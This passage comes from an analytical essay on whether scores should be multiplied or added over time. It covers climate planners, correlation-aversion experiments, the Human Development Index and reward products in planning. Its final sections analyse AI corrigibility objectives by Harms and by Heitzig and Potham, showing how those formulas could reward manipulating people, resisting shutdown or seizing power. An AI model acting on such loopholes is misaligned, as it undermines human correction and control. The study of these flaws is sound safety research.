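Bommier and colleagues wanted to compare the planners without making one more patient than the other. In an economy where consumption and the risk of collapse μ are constant, the additive planner discounts at μ + θ and the multiplicative planner at μ + εu(c). Setting ε equal to θ/u(c) makes the two rates the same. Both planners then choose the same long-run capital, consumption and interest rate if they ignore the effect of emissions on the risk.

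Bommier and colleagues based their numbers on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, including its time preference of 1.5 percent a year. The planners' paths under business as usual were almost identical, and remained so when productivity rose by 5 percent. The background risk of collapse is 0.001 percent a year, which gives a 90 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the carbon stock triples, emissions add another 0.01 percentage points a year in the low-risk case and a hundred times as much in the high-risk case.

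Once the planners take the effect of emissions into account, their policies diverge.

| Risk from emissions | Additive planner | Multiplicative planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Never uses cleaner production; carbon stays close to business as usual | Starts cleaner production after 15 periods; carbon stays below twice its pre-industrial level |
| High | Waits before using cleaner production, then makes a modest change | Gives up about 40 percent of output at once; consumption and carbon stay at or below their 2010 levels |

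The additive planner's policy in the high-risk case is close to the multiplicative planner's in the low-risk case. Bommier and colleagues conclude that switching from the additive to the multiplicative formula has about the same effect as multiplying the risk from emissions by 100. The abstract of an earlier version (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) also gives this figure. The published abstract (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) omits it but keeps the conclusion that the multiplicative planner cuts emissions more.

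If consumption and risk are constant and the discount rates match, the multiplicative planner will give up 1 + θ/μ times as much consumption as the additive planner for the same small reduction in risk. This ratio rises as collapse becomes less likely. With θ at 1.5 percent, it is 2.5 when the annual risk of collapse, μ, is 1 percent, 16 when the risk is 0.1 percent, and about 1,500 when it is 0.001 percent.

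Under these conditions, the expected utility of the future is the same in the multiplicative and additive formulas, but the value of consumption differs. When collapse is unlikely, the multiplicative planner expects a long history whose value is already close to the ceiling, so a little more or less consumption barely changes that value. The multiplicative planner therefore gives up much more consumption than the additive planner, who has no such ceiling.

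### What the calibration leaves open

Both planners fit the same business-as-usual economy, so the fit is no evidence for either formula. We can infer from an interest rate how strongly people discount the future, but not whether they do so from impatience or from aversion to risk over whole histories. Bommier and colleagues say they don't consider one formula more appropriate than the other. But their result shows that accepting market interest rates as a guide doesn't settle how much a planner should spend on preventing a collapse.

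The size of the gap also depends on the additive planner's rate of time preference. When Bommier and colleagues lowered it to 0.1 percent, the figure in Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics, and recalibrated the multiplicative planner to match, the two policies became very close, mainly because the additive planner cut emissions much more. Someone who thinks impatience is no reason to neglect later generations can therefore get most of the extra caution by adding utilities and discounting less.

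The assumed severity of a collapse can affect the planner's path as much as the choice of formula. An additive planner who expects consumption after a collapse to be about $10 a year, a level Bommier and colleagues associate with human extinction, follows nearly the same path as a multiplicative planner who expects $1,000. These consumption levels and the probabilities of collapse are illustrations rather than estimates.

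None of these results shows whether later gains should offset a temporary catastrophe, because the model has only one kind of catastrophe, which is permanent by assumption.

Economists also disagree about whether catastrophe avoidance is desirable. Bommier and colleagues cite Marc Fleurbaey, who argues for risk equity because a planner may dislike outcomes in which some people do much better than others. Keeney and Peter Fishburn favor catastrophe avoidance. Fishburn found spreading risks especially appealing where humanity's survival is at stake. His reason is persuasive for extinction, but much less so for a loss humanity will recover from.

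Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, reaches a similar formula without any ethical axioms. He starts from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and allows people to dislike risk for its own sake, beyond their wish for steady consumption. He then requires that they rank gambles in the same way at every date and never pay for information they can't use. Together these conditions eliminate pure time preference, leaving an undiscounted sum of utilities over time and a constant aversion to risk in that sum. Traeger's planner still gives less weight to expected future utility when uncertainty grows over time. But when the history is known, the formula simply adds utilities across periods, so his argument strengthens the case for the multiplicative planner's attitude to risk but doesn't support a ban on offsetting.

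Fillon (2024), in *Climate uncertainties*, reports later work with Céline Guivarch and Nicolas Taconet that keeps both time preference and aversion to risk over whole histories. In their model, crossing a climate threshold does irreversible economic damage but does not end civilisation. With a possible 10 percent increase in damage, adding this aversion to risk raises the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne, by 30 percent. Without the added aversion, the planner would have to lower the rate of time preference from 1.5 to 1 percent a year to get the same increase. The effect grows more than proportionally with the possible damage, so it could be very large for a total collapse even though it is modest here. A drawback of combining the two attitudes, as Traeger points out, is that the planner would pay to learn about the future sooner even when the knowledge could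 not change any decision.

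## Choice experiments and a public index that multiplies

Some economic models assume that people dislike having bad periods come together, and economists have run experiments to test this. A typical test, based on Richard's pair of gambles, pays participants at two dates. The matched option gives them either two large payments or two small ones. The mixed option gives them one of each, in random order. If each outcome is equally likely, both options offer the same chance of a large payment at each date, so a preference for the mixed option shows correlation aversion.

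As with Richard's gambles, the pure product predicts the opposite preference. With payments of €10 and €5, the matched option has an expected product of 62.5 and the mixed option one of 50. Adding the same amount of other income to every payment doesn't change the prediction, because the matched option still leads by 12.5, half the square of the difference between the payments.

### Danish adults and large prizes

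*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2009 run of the test with 413 people chosen to represent Denmark's adult population. Each participant made 40 choices with one pair of prizes, such as 3,850 and 100 kroner. The two payments were between two weeks and a year apart. Within each set of ten choices, the chance of two large payments under the matched option rose from 10 to 100 percent. Participants had a one in ten chance of being paid for one of their choices.

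The point at which a participant switches to the matched option shows their attitude to correlation. For these prizes, someone who maximises the expected product prefers the matched option whenever the chance of two large payments is above about 2.5 percent, so they would choose it every time. Someone who adds utilities switches at 50 percent. Andersen and colleagues' estimates imply that, ignoring discounting, the average Dane switches at about 58 percent.

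To distinguish correlation aversion from ordinary risk aversion and impatience, Andersen and colleagues also had participants choose between gambles paid at once and between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Their model adds the discounted utilities of the two payments and raises the sum to the power 1 − η, where an η of zero means indifference to correlation. They estimate η at 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40. The estimate rises to 0.47 if the model allows people to give some probabilities more weight than others.

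The effect is large in money terms. When a participant has an equal chance of receiving 3,850 kroner at each of two dates or 100 kroner at each, the expected total is 3,950 kroner. The average participant would give up 1,522 kroner of that total to receive the same certain amount at each date instead, and Andersen and colleagues attribute 612 of the 1,522 to correlation aversion.

Correlation aversion doesn't affect how the model ranks payments that are certain, because raising a sum to a positive power doesn't change which sum is larger. The estimates imply that someone due 1,000 kroner at each of two dates would give up the first payment if the second rose to about 2,900, again ignoring discounting. But this is weak evidence that later gains can offset a zero, because Andersen and colleagues chose a formula in which the utility of receiving nothing is finite, so some later payment would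 always be enough.

They end by asking how much extra consumption in good years would make up for spells of poverty, using examples from households in Ethiopia. They argue that a rigorous answer must allow for correlation aversion, which is right when nobody knows which years will be bad. If the pattern is known in advance, the answer in their model depends only on the discount rate and on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

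### A measurement without a formula

*Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (Rohde and Yu, 2022) measured the attitude without assuming a utility formula. Rohde and Yu asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today would be as good as each gamble. The main gamble paid €5 or €10 with equal probability on each date, and the dates were four or 23 weeks apart. Besides the matched and mixed versions, they included an independent version in which a separate draw settled each payment. They paid every student for one randomly selected decision, and students earned €18.80 on average.

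On average, students valued the mixed version more than the matched one, by 6 to 8 percent of the independent version's value. But depending on the comparison, 34 to 38 percent were indifferent to correlation and 12 to 17 percent preferred more of it. Rohde and Yu compare their results with an earlier experiment by Sebastian Ebert and Gijs van de Kuilen, whose subjects made the correlation-averse choice 1.92 times out of three on average. Rohde and Yu's students made that choice 1.24 times, perhaps partly because they could also express indifference, which Ebert and van de Kuilen did not allow.

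Another gamble in the experiment paid €30 with 25 percent probability at each date and nothing otherwise. Receiving nothing is the closest these experiments come to a period with a score of zero. The matched version has an expected product of 225, four times that of the independent version, because it is four times as likely to pay €30 twice. Yet 42 to 46 percent of students valued the independent version more highly, and only 21 to 26 percent the matched version.

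The independent version also tests a broader class of theories. It is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between the matched and mixed versions. Anyone who gives each history a number and maximises its expected value must therefore rank the independent version between the other two, or be indifferent among all three. This holds whether the number is a sum, a product or Keeney's combination of the two. Rohde and Yu found that between 58 and 68 percent of students violated this pattern, for example by disliking the matched version but being indifferent between the independent and mixed ones.

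Some of these violations may be measurement errors. Both comparisons use the value a student gives to the independent version, but with opposite signs. If the student overstates that value, they seem to dislike matched payments more, and like mixed payments less, than they do. Rohde and Yu found that students who showed more of one kind of correlation aversion tended to show less of the other, which such errors would produce.

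Correlation aversion need not reflect a considered view about what makes a history good. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) derives it from the way people shift their attention between possible payments. In one of the model's examples, people are averse to correlation when a key parameter is 100 and seek it when the parameter is 1. A planner has little reason to copy an attitude that comes from limited attention. This matters for policy because, according to *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023), correlation aversion drives many of the results that economists get from a popular family of models, including results about climate policy.

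### What small payments cannot show

A participant who dislikes the matched option may dislike only the uncertain total. In Rohde and Yu's main gamble, the mixed version always pays €15 in total, while the matched version pays either €10 or €20. Someone who can save or borrow has little reason to care when the money arrives, so caution about the total would explain choosing the mixed version. Rohde and Yu doubt that this explains their results, because they found similar attitudes when the payments were 23 weeks apart, but many students could save €10 for that long.

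The aversion does not seem to be confined to money. Andersen and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people gambles over gallons of petrol and pounds of minced beef. All but two preferred gambles that mixed good and bad outcomes, though the experiment did not involve different dates.

None of these experiments involves anything close to a catastrophe, since at worst a participant receives little or nothing and carries on as before. The same person receives both payments, so nobody bears a loss for someone else's benefit. Rohde and Yu say that attitudes to losses and to outcomes other than money remain to be studied.

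The gambles also do not test the central claim about offsetting, which concerns histories that are certain. The results count against the expected product as a description of how people choose, but they are compatible with a planner who ranks known histories by their product and averages a different number under uncertainty, since such a planner can also be averse to correlation. Testing the claim about offsetting would require asking people to choose between known sequences, one of which contains a catastrophe.

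Correlation aversion can also apply to different goods. Andersen and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which private donors to developing countries were averse to correlation between access to water and better sanitation. They contrast these donors with aid agencies, which tend to treat different kinds of aid as complements, each worth more when the other is present. Multiplying the scores of different goods also treats them as complements. The Human Development Index, the best-known public index of human progress, has done this since 2010.

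### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines a country's health, education and income. Until 2009 the index was the arithmetic mean of three scores between 0 and 1. The *Human Development Report 2010* replaced it with the geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The health score is the country's life expectancy minus 20 years, divided by the highest life expectancy on record minus 20 years. The record was 83.2 years in 2010. The education score combines the average schooling of adults with the schooling children can expect. The income score rises with the logarithm of income per person and is 0 at $163 a year.

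The UNDP made the change so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another. It wanted poor performance on any dimension to show up in the index and countries with balanced progress to rank higher. With the geometric mean, a 1 percent fall in one of the three scores lowers the index by the same percentage whichever score falls.

The table shows how much this matters for Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the two lowest-ranked countries in 2010, by applying both means to the data in that year's report.

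| | Zimbabwe | DR Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 47 years | 48 years |
| Income per person | $176 | $291 |
| Health score | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Education score | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Income score | 0.012 | 0.089 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Geometric mean | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Zimbabwe's better schooling puts it ahead under the arithmetic mean, but it comes last by a wide margin under the geometric mean because its income score is so close to zero.

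That income score depends heavily on where the UNDP put the zero. It chose $163, Zimbabwe's income in 2008, because this was the lowest on record. A country at that level would have an index of zero however healthy and educated its people were. In 2011 the UNDP lowered the minimum to $100. Applying the new minimum to the figures in the table raises Zimbabwe's index from 0.14 to 0.26 and the Congo's from 0.24 to 0.29.

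The UNDP also publishes a version of the index adjusted for inequality, which requires geometric means across individuals. Some people have no schooling or no income, so the UNDP adds a year to everyone's schooling and replaces zero incomes with a small positive amount. Like the floors discussed earlier, these adjustments stop a single zero from making the result zero.

### Ravallion's objection

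Martin Ravallion (2010), then at the World Bank, objected to the new formula in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He asked how much extra income would leave a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, the 2010 formula gives the answer as

income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20).

In Zimbabwe, this comes to about 50 cents per person a year. In Qatar, which had an income of about $79,000 and a life expectancy of 76, it comes to about $8,800. Ravallion warned that a poor country's health system could collapse while its index went up, if its economy grew a little. Under the formula, about $8 of extra yearly income per person would have kept Zimbabwe's index the same if its life expectancy had fallen by ten years. He also thought the index valued extra schooling far too highly compared with what schooling adds to earnings.

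Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011) that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. They argued that it isn't a formula for governments to maximise, so its trade-offs shouldn't be read as the price of a year of life. In their view, income stands for capabilities other than health and education, and an extra dollar buys far more of these in a poor country than in a rich one.

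The reply explains why the dollar figure should be lower in Zimbabwe than in Qatar, but not why it should be as low as 50 cents. The income score is logarithmic, so an extra dollar already counts for more in a poor country. If the UNDP had kept the arithmetic mean with the same scores, a year of life expectancy would have been worth about $18 in Zimbabwe and $8,200 in Qatar. Switching to multiplication barely changed Qatar's figure but cut Zimbabwe's by a factor of about 36. Much of the problem came from the choice of minimum income, the level at which the income score is zero, since lowering it to $100 raises Zimbabwe's figure to about $3.70.

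The UNDP multiplied the scores to limit offsetting, but in Zimbabwe this made it much easier for income to offset a loss of health. A product gives the most weight to the score closest to zero, so tiny gains there can make up for large losses elsewhere. Multiplying period scores has the same effect, since raising one century's score from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for halving any other century's score.

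Ravallion instead suggested a formula that Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003. It raises each score to a power below 1 and then averages the results. Low scores still get extra weight, but the weight depends only on the score, so a very low income no longer makes health nearly worthless. The drawback is that a high enough score on one dimension can offset a zero on another.

### Dimensions and periods

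The Human Development Index multiplies scores for health, education and income, but the UNDP calculates it separately for each year. A disastrous year therefore has no effect on the index a decade later if all three have recovered.

The case for multiplying scores is stronger across dimensions than across periods. Health, education and income benefit the same people at the same time, and each makes the others more useful. A large income is worth little to someone who dies at 30. Different centuries contain different people, and someone born in 2300 can enjoy good health whether or not people in 2100 did. If the earlier century left lasting damage, the planner can record it in the later periods' scores.

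### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the idea of multiplied dimensions to the whole future. They ask how likely humanity is to achieve most of what it could if it survives but makes no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

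Their answer is pessimistic, because they think a single flaw can destroy most of a future's value. They describe a future in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and abundance. It could still go badly wrong if, for example, these people mistreated digital minds or misunderstood what makes a life go well. They might never notice, just as most past societies did not see what was wrong with slavery.

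Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could matter so much because the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a product of only 0.1. They compare this to a person who has chronic pain or severe depression but whose life is otherwise going well. They say that person's life may be much closer to average than to excellent.

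In the toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The results match a model with five factors. The expected value of the future is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034. The best feasible future, defined here as the 99.9th percentile, reaches about 0.48. In this model, only about 1.5 percent of futures are mostly great.

The model illustrates their conclusion more than it supports it, because the result depends on assuming that the factors are independent and that every score is equally likely. If a society that gets one factor right is more likely to get the others right, good futures are more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue, without relying on the toy model, that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great on most plausible moral views.

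A view can multiply factors and still add up time periods. Moorhouse and MacAskill's first example of a multiplicative view is total utilitarianism, which values a future by its total wellbeing. That total is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a vast future is worth almost nothing if its inhabitants have almost no wellbeing. But the total is also the sum of the wellbeing in each century, so later gains can offset a century with no wellbeing.

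For other views, the order of the steps matters. Suppose two factors, happiness and freedom, both score 0 in one century and 1 in the next. If the planner multiplies the factors within each century and then averages over time, the history's value is 0.5. If the planner first averages each factor over time and then multiplies, the value is 0.25. The value is 0 only if the planner also multiplies across the centuries. The argument that one flaw can ruin a future concerns flaws that last, such as a permanent denial of rights to digital minds, so it doesn't support multiplying across centuries.

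Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value makes the step harder to defend. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two. On this scale, a history with one ruined century and thousands of flourishing ones has a value of 0 only if it is no better than extinction.

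## Multiplied rewards in automated planning

Programs that plan a robot's route or learn to play a game also score each step, and nearly all of them add the scores. Some computer scientists have worked out how to multiply the scores instead. Their methods show how a planner who follows the product rule would act when each choice affects later ones.

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The rewards correspond to period scores. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state.

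### Planning backwards

Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that a planner can find the best policy by starting at the end. Once the planner knows the value V′ of every state at the next step, these formulas give the value V of a state with reward r:

Sum rule: V = r + (highest expected V′ that any action offers)

Product rule: V = r × (highest expected V′ that any action offers)

After the last step, V′ is 0 under the sum rule and 1 under the product rule, because those numbers leave the total unchanged.

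Suppose a planner chooses between a steady score of 0.9 for four steps and a sacrifice that scores 0.1 in the first step and 1.5 in the other three. The table shows the calculation backwards from the last step.

| | Last step | Last two | Last three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, sum | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Sacrifice, sum | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Steady, product | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
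| Sacrifice, product | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 0.34 |

When looking four steps ahead, a planner that adds rewards chooses the sacrifice, while one that multiplies them chooses the steady path. With six steps, the product is 0.76 for the sacrifice and 0.53 for the steady path, so the multiplying planner chooses the sacrifice too.

The recursion for products fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose a state with a reward of −1 leads to a choice between rewards of 2 and 5. Working backwards, the planner picks 5 and ends up with −5, although picking 2 would have given −2. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the options, so the planner would have to track the worst continuation as well as the best.

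With rewards of zero or more, the recursion also works under uncertainty, because the expected value of the current reward times the product of future rewards is the current reward times the expected product. The minimum lacks this property. If the current score is 0.5 and the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the lower of the two scores is 0.25 on average, but the lower of 0.5 and the average next score is 0.5. A planner who judges histories by their worst period therefore has to treat the lowest score so far as part of the current state. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) describes in general which rules fit this kind of planning, including a discounted maximum and the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return by its variability.

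*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) starts from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can take the form of a discounted sum of rewards. The product rule fits this hypothesis, though it seems to be a counterexample, because a planner can rewrite it as a sum. The planner includes the product so far in the description of the state and rewards each step with the change in that product. In the sacrifice, the product starts at 1 and changes by −0.9, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1125, which leaves 0.3375. Choosing between the two rules therefore mainly means deciding whether the reward for a step should depend on everything that came before it, as it does here.

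### Futures without an end

Baier and colleagues study planners that maximise the expected product of rewards over an endless future. They merge every state with a reward of zero into a single state with no exit. This doesn't change any product, since a product stays at zero after one zero reward, but it makes every temporary catastrophe in the model permanent.

The product of infinitely many rewards usually goes to zero or infinity. A future that scores 0.9 in every period therefore gets the same total score as immediate extinction, zero. When the world keeps moving among the same states, the result depends on the long-run average of the logarithm of the reward. The product goes to zero if this average is negative and to infinity if it is positive. If the average is zero, the product stays within finite, positive limits only when the rewards on every loop from a state back to itself multiply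 to 1. Otherwise it keeps swinging between values arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large ones.

Discounting solves this problem for sums by giving later scores less weight. The equivalent for products is to raise later scores to smaller and smaller powers, but zero to any positive power is still zero. A ruined century with a score of zero would therefore make the whole product zero, whether it happened today or a million years from now.

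The expected product can be infinite even if the world is certain to reach a final state eventually. Suppose a state has a reward of 3, and at each step the world has an even chance of moving to a final state with a reward of 1. The world spends two steps in the first state on average, which contributes 6 to the expected sum. The expected product is infinite, because each extra step in the first state halves the probability but triples the product. It would be finite only if the reward times the probability of staying were below 1. A planner who maximises the expected product would accept a near-certain catastrophe for any chance of reaching such a state.

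A very long future and an endless one can also call for opposite choices. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, each round multiplies the product by 2 or by ⅓ with equal probability. The expected product grows by a factor of 7/6 per round and reaches about 5 million after 100 rounds. But, as in the coin game described earlier, the product tends to zero in almost every history, so the expected value of the endless product is zero. A planner maximizing the expected product would therefore prefer this gamble to a steady score of 1 over any finite number of rounds, but prefer the steady score over an endless future.

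### Finding the best policy

To compute the best policy, Baier and colleagues first identify the parts of the model where endless repetition makes the value zero or infinite. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest values for which each state is worth at least its reward times the expected value of the next state, whichever action the planner takes. If no finite values meet this condition, the expected product is infinite.

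The best policy usually depends only on the current state, because positive past scores cancel out when comparing options. The exception is when the product swings up and down without limit and the planner can leave at any time. The planner can then wait until the product is enormous before leaving, which requires tracking the product so far.

For additive rewards, a program can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For products, Baier and colleagues prove such a limit only for memory, so the running time might grow exponentially. The hard part is telling whether the average logarithm is positive or negative, which can require comparing two enormous whole numbers using only their factors and exponents. Nobody has proved that a fast method exists, although one does if either of two conjectures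 in number theory is true.

This difficulty disappears if every policy is certain to reach a final state, because the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. A history with a fixed number of periods always meets this condition. The objections to multiplying period scores are therefore ethical, and computing the product isn't a serious obstacle.

Planners who add rewards can use the same methods. Suppose a risk-averse planner gives a total reward w the utility 1 − 2^(−λw), where a larger λ means greater aversion to risk. Like the negative exponential described earlier, this utility ranks known histories by their sums. Maximising its expected value means minimising the expected product of the factors 2^(−λr), one for each reward r. In the four-step example with λ = 1, the product is about 0.04 for the sacrifice and 0.08 for the steady path, so this planner chooses the sacrifice.

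### Where chance separates the two rules

Multiplying scores and adding their logarithms can lead to different choices under uncertainty. Baier and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a guaranteed product of 4 and a gamble that doubles the product repeatedly, with a 40 percent chance of continuing after each doubling. The gamble's expected product is 6, so a planner who maximises the expected product takes it, even though it beats the guaranteed option only 16 percent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the guaranteed option scores 2 and the gamble averages 5/3, so a planner who maximises the average logarithm chooses the guaranteed option.

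Yao and Sun derive exact solutions for a standard problem in control engineering. In its simplest form, a machine is a distance s from its target, and the planner applies a correction a. The next distance is s + a plus random noise. Each step has a cost of s² + a². One planner minimises the expected total cost, while the other gives each step a score of e^(−cost) and maximises the expected product of the scores.

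Without noise, the two planners behave identically. If only one correction remains before the final step, both remove half the distance. The planner that adds rewards still removes half however large the noise is, while the planner that multiplies them removes 40 percent if the noise variance is 0.25 and 25 percent if it is 1.

Yao and Sun criticize the additive solution for ignoring noise, and they expect the multiplicative one to do better when noise is large. But for anyone worried about disasters, the multiplicative solution adjusts for noise in the wrong direction. Its score of e^(−cost) is close to zero for any large error, so a worse error barely lowers the expected product. When noise makes large errors likely anyway, the multiplicative planner does less to prevent them. A planner with the exponential utility described above does more to prevent them as noise grows. With λ set so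 that the factor for each step is e^(cost), it removes 67 percent of the distance when the variance is 0.25.

Yao and Sun also prove that multiplying rewards can approximate adding them. If a planner replaces each reward R with e^(κR) and multiplies, the best policy approaches the additive one as κ shrinks towards zero. The proof covers any additive rewards with an upper limit. Adding can't generally reproduce multiplying if each additive reward can depend only on the current state and action. Yao and Sun conclude that multiplying is the more general framework. That generality is useful to engineers, but it weakens the ethical argument, because a framework that can reproduce nearly every additive policy doesn't rule out the sacrifices those policies involve.

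Planners can guard against rare disasters without multiplying rewards. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) applies *conditional value-at-risk*, the average result in the worst cases (such as the worst 10 percent), to the sum of the rewards. In one simulation, a traveller crosses a grid to reach a goal, and random slips can send it into a lava pit. More risk-averse travellers take a wider detour around the pit.

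The caution can grow quickly if the planner applies the measure again at every step. Suppose each step carries a 5 percent chance of death. Death then makes up half of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, so the planner acts as if it had only a 50 percent chance of surviving each step. It values a reward of 1 after three steps at only 0.125, although the true chance of surviving to collect it is 86 percent. But when a history is certain, the worst 10 percent of outcomes is just that history, so the measure equals the ordinary sum. This planner would therefore give up a lot to avoid a small risk of disaster, but would still choose a certain disaster if the later gains were large enough.

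### Harms's measure of corrigibility

Researchers who propose objectives for AI systems also have to decide what to multiply and what to add. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, argue that it should be the system's overriding objective. Max Harms had already proposed a formula for it in 2024:

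corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

In this formula, people have power to the extent that acting on their own values produces better results, by those values, than acting on randomly chosen ones. Empowerment is the power they have under the system's policy minus the power they would have if the system did nothing. Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how close people's values are to what they would be if the system did nothing. Harms included the similarity term to discourage the system from manipulating people.

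Harms chose a product because he saw no obvious way to decide how much change in people's values a unit of empowerment is worth, or even what the units should be. In a product, a low value for either factor pulls down the whole score. For example, an empowerment of 10 with a similarity of 0.9 gives 9, while an empowerment of 50 with a similarity of 0.1 gives only 5. If the system added the factors instead, the second policy would win easily. Manipulation can still win under multiplication, because an empowerment of 100 would raise the second policy's score to 10. Harms assumes that similarity never reaches exactly zero, so the formula never rules a policy out with a score of zero.

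For situations with several time steps, Harms calculated the product at each step and averaged these products across steps. Later gains can therefore offset a temporary loss of all the benefit that the system provides. For example, one step that scores 0 followed by nine that score 10 has the same average as ten steps that score 9.

The average also creates a problem with negative scores. Suppose the system reduces people's power at one step to increase it at others, so that empowerment at that step is −10. With a similarity of 0.9, the step scores −9, but if the system changes people's values until similarity falls to 0.1, the score rises to −1. Harms included the similarity factor to prevent manipulation, but when empowerment is negative, the factor rewards manipulation.

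Harms himself had other objections to the average. Because every step counts equally, a first-day command to make paperclips would keep influencing the system, however often people later changed their minds. The system might also refuse to shut down, since people at later steps could want its help. If the system had done nothing, people would probably have replaced it with another, which might have changed their values over the years. The similarity factor would then push the first system to change their values in the same way.

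Multiplying scores across time wouldn't solve the shutdown problem. If the system shuts down, its empowerment is zero at every later step. If it refuses, it might score zero at the present step and do well afterwards. Either way, the product is zero, so the system has no reason to obey. Harms instead suggested giving much more weight to the present, using the system's own estimate of what time it is.

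Harms later warned that the formula was critically flawed and recommended discarding it except as a cautionary tale. The flaw is in its definition of power, which subtracts the value of outcomes in which people's actions reflect other values. A very capable system could raise the measure by making those outcomes terrible. It could obey people whose actions didn't match their values and ruin the world whenever the two did match. Ruining the world in the matching cases would lower only the term that the formula subtracts, which would raise the score. But people's actions usually do match their values, so the system would usually ruin the world. The similarity factor offers little protection, since it measures only whether people's values have changed. Harms considered dropping the subtraction, but worried that the system might then seize power whenever a command was ambiguous.

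### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham designed the 2025 objective described earlier so that an AI system could preserve people's power without knowing their actual goals. Each period's penalty is the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone alive, raised to the power 1.1, where W is a person's power in bits. The system tries to keep the expected sum of these penalties low, with each period counting 99 percent as much as the one before.

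The formula favors caution in several ways. It squares the probability of reaching each goal, so a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0. It also protects each person's last choice. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it in the same period.

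Later gains can still offset a fall to 0 bits. With one person and a baseline of 1 bit, the penalty is about 0.47 per step. A fall to 0 bits for one step raises that step's penalty to 1, an increase of 0.53. Each later step at 2 bits lowers the penalty by about 0.25 before discounting, so three such steps offset the loss. Raising the exponent from 1.1 to 3 makes the loss harder to offset, but still possible. Even with nearly unlimited power in later steps, it would take eight of them, compared with two under the original exponent.

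A deeper collapse can be impossible to offset. Power falls below 0 bits when people have no influence and chance decides among many outcomes. A single step at −6 bits adds a penalty of about 97, while with the baseline of 1 bit, perfect conditions in every later step of an endless future would lower the discounted penalty by only about 46. Without discounting, however, a long enough future could offset any finite penalty. Heitzig and Potham also require the list of possible goals to be broad enough that the penalty never becomes infinite, which excludes the one kind of collapse that no future could offset, whatever the discount rate.

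The same discounting gives distant generations little protection. If the collapse to −6 bits happens 500 steps from now, its discounted penalty is only about 0.64. Raising power from 1 bit to 2 in the first three steps is enough to offset it. The system would therefore reject a collapse now, however large the later benefit, but could accept an equally severe one in the distant future for a modest benefit now.

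Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective could shift power between periods, but say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased total power. In their simulation, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside so that a person could pass. This doesn't test the question, because the person never had to give up any power along the way.

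Heitzig and Potham also make the system's choices partly random, in case the formula leaves out something important, so it doesn't always choose the option with the lowest penalty. With the setting they used in the simulation, the system still has about a 3 percent chance of choosing an option with twice the expected penalty of the only alternative. It could therefore choose even a collapse that no later gain could offset, though this is unlikely, and the chance becomes negligible if the penalty is large enough.

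## Moral judgements about a temporary catastrophe

Whether later good times should offset a catastrophe is a moral question, and a formula for combining scores is not enough to answer it. Philosophers approach such questions through cases, some of which support a ban on offsetting harm to some people with benefits to others. Multiplying scores instead limits how far good periods can offset bad ones.

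### Who bears the loss

A painful operation can be worth bearing because the patient who suffers also enjoys better health for years afterwards. Chappell and Meissner make the same point about a visit to the dentist in *Separateness of Persons*. If a catastrophe kills a generation and later generations prosper as a result, the people who died get none of the benefit.

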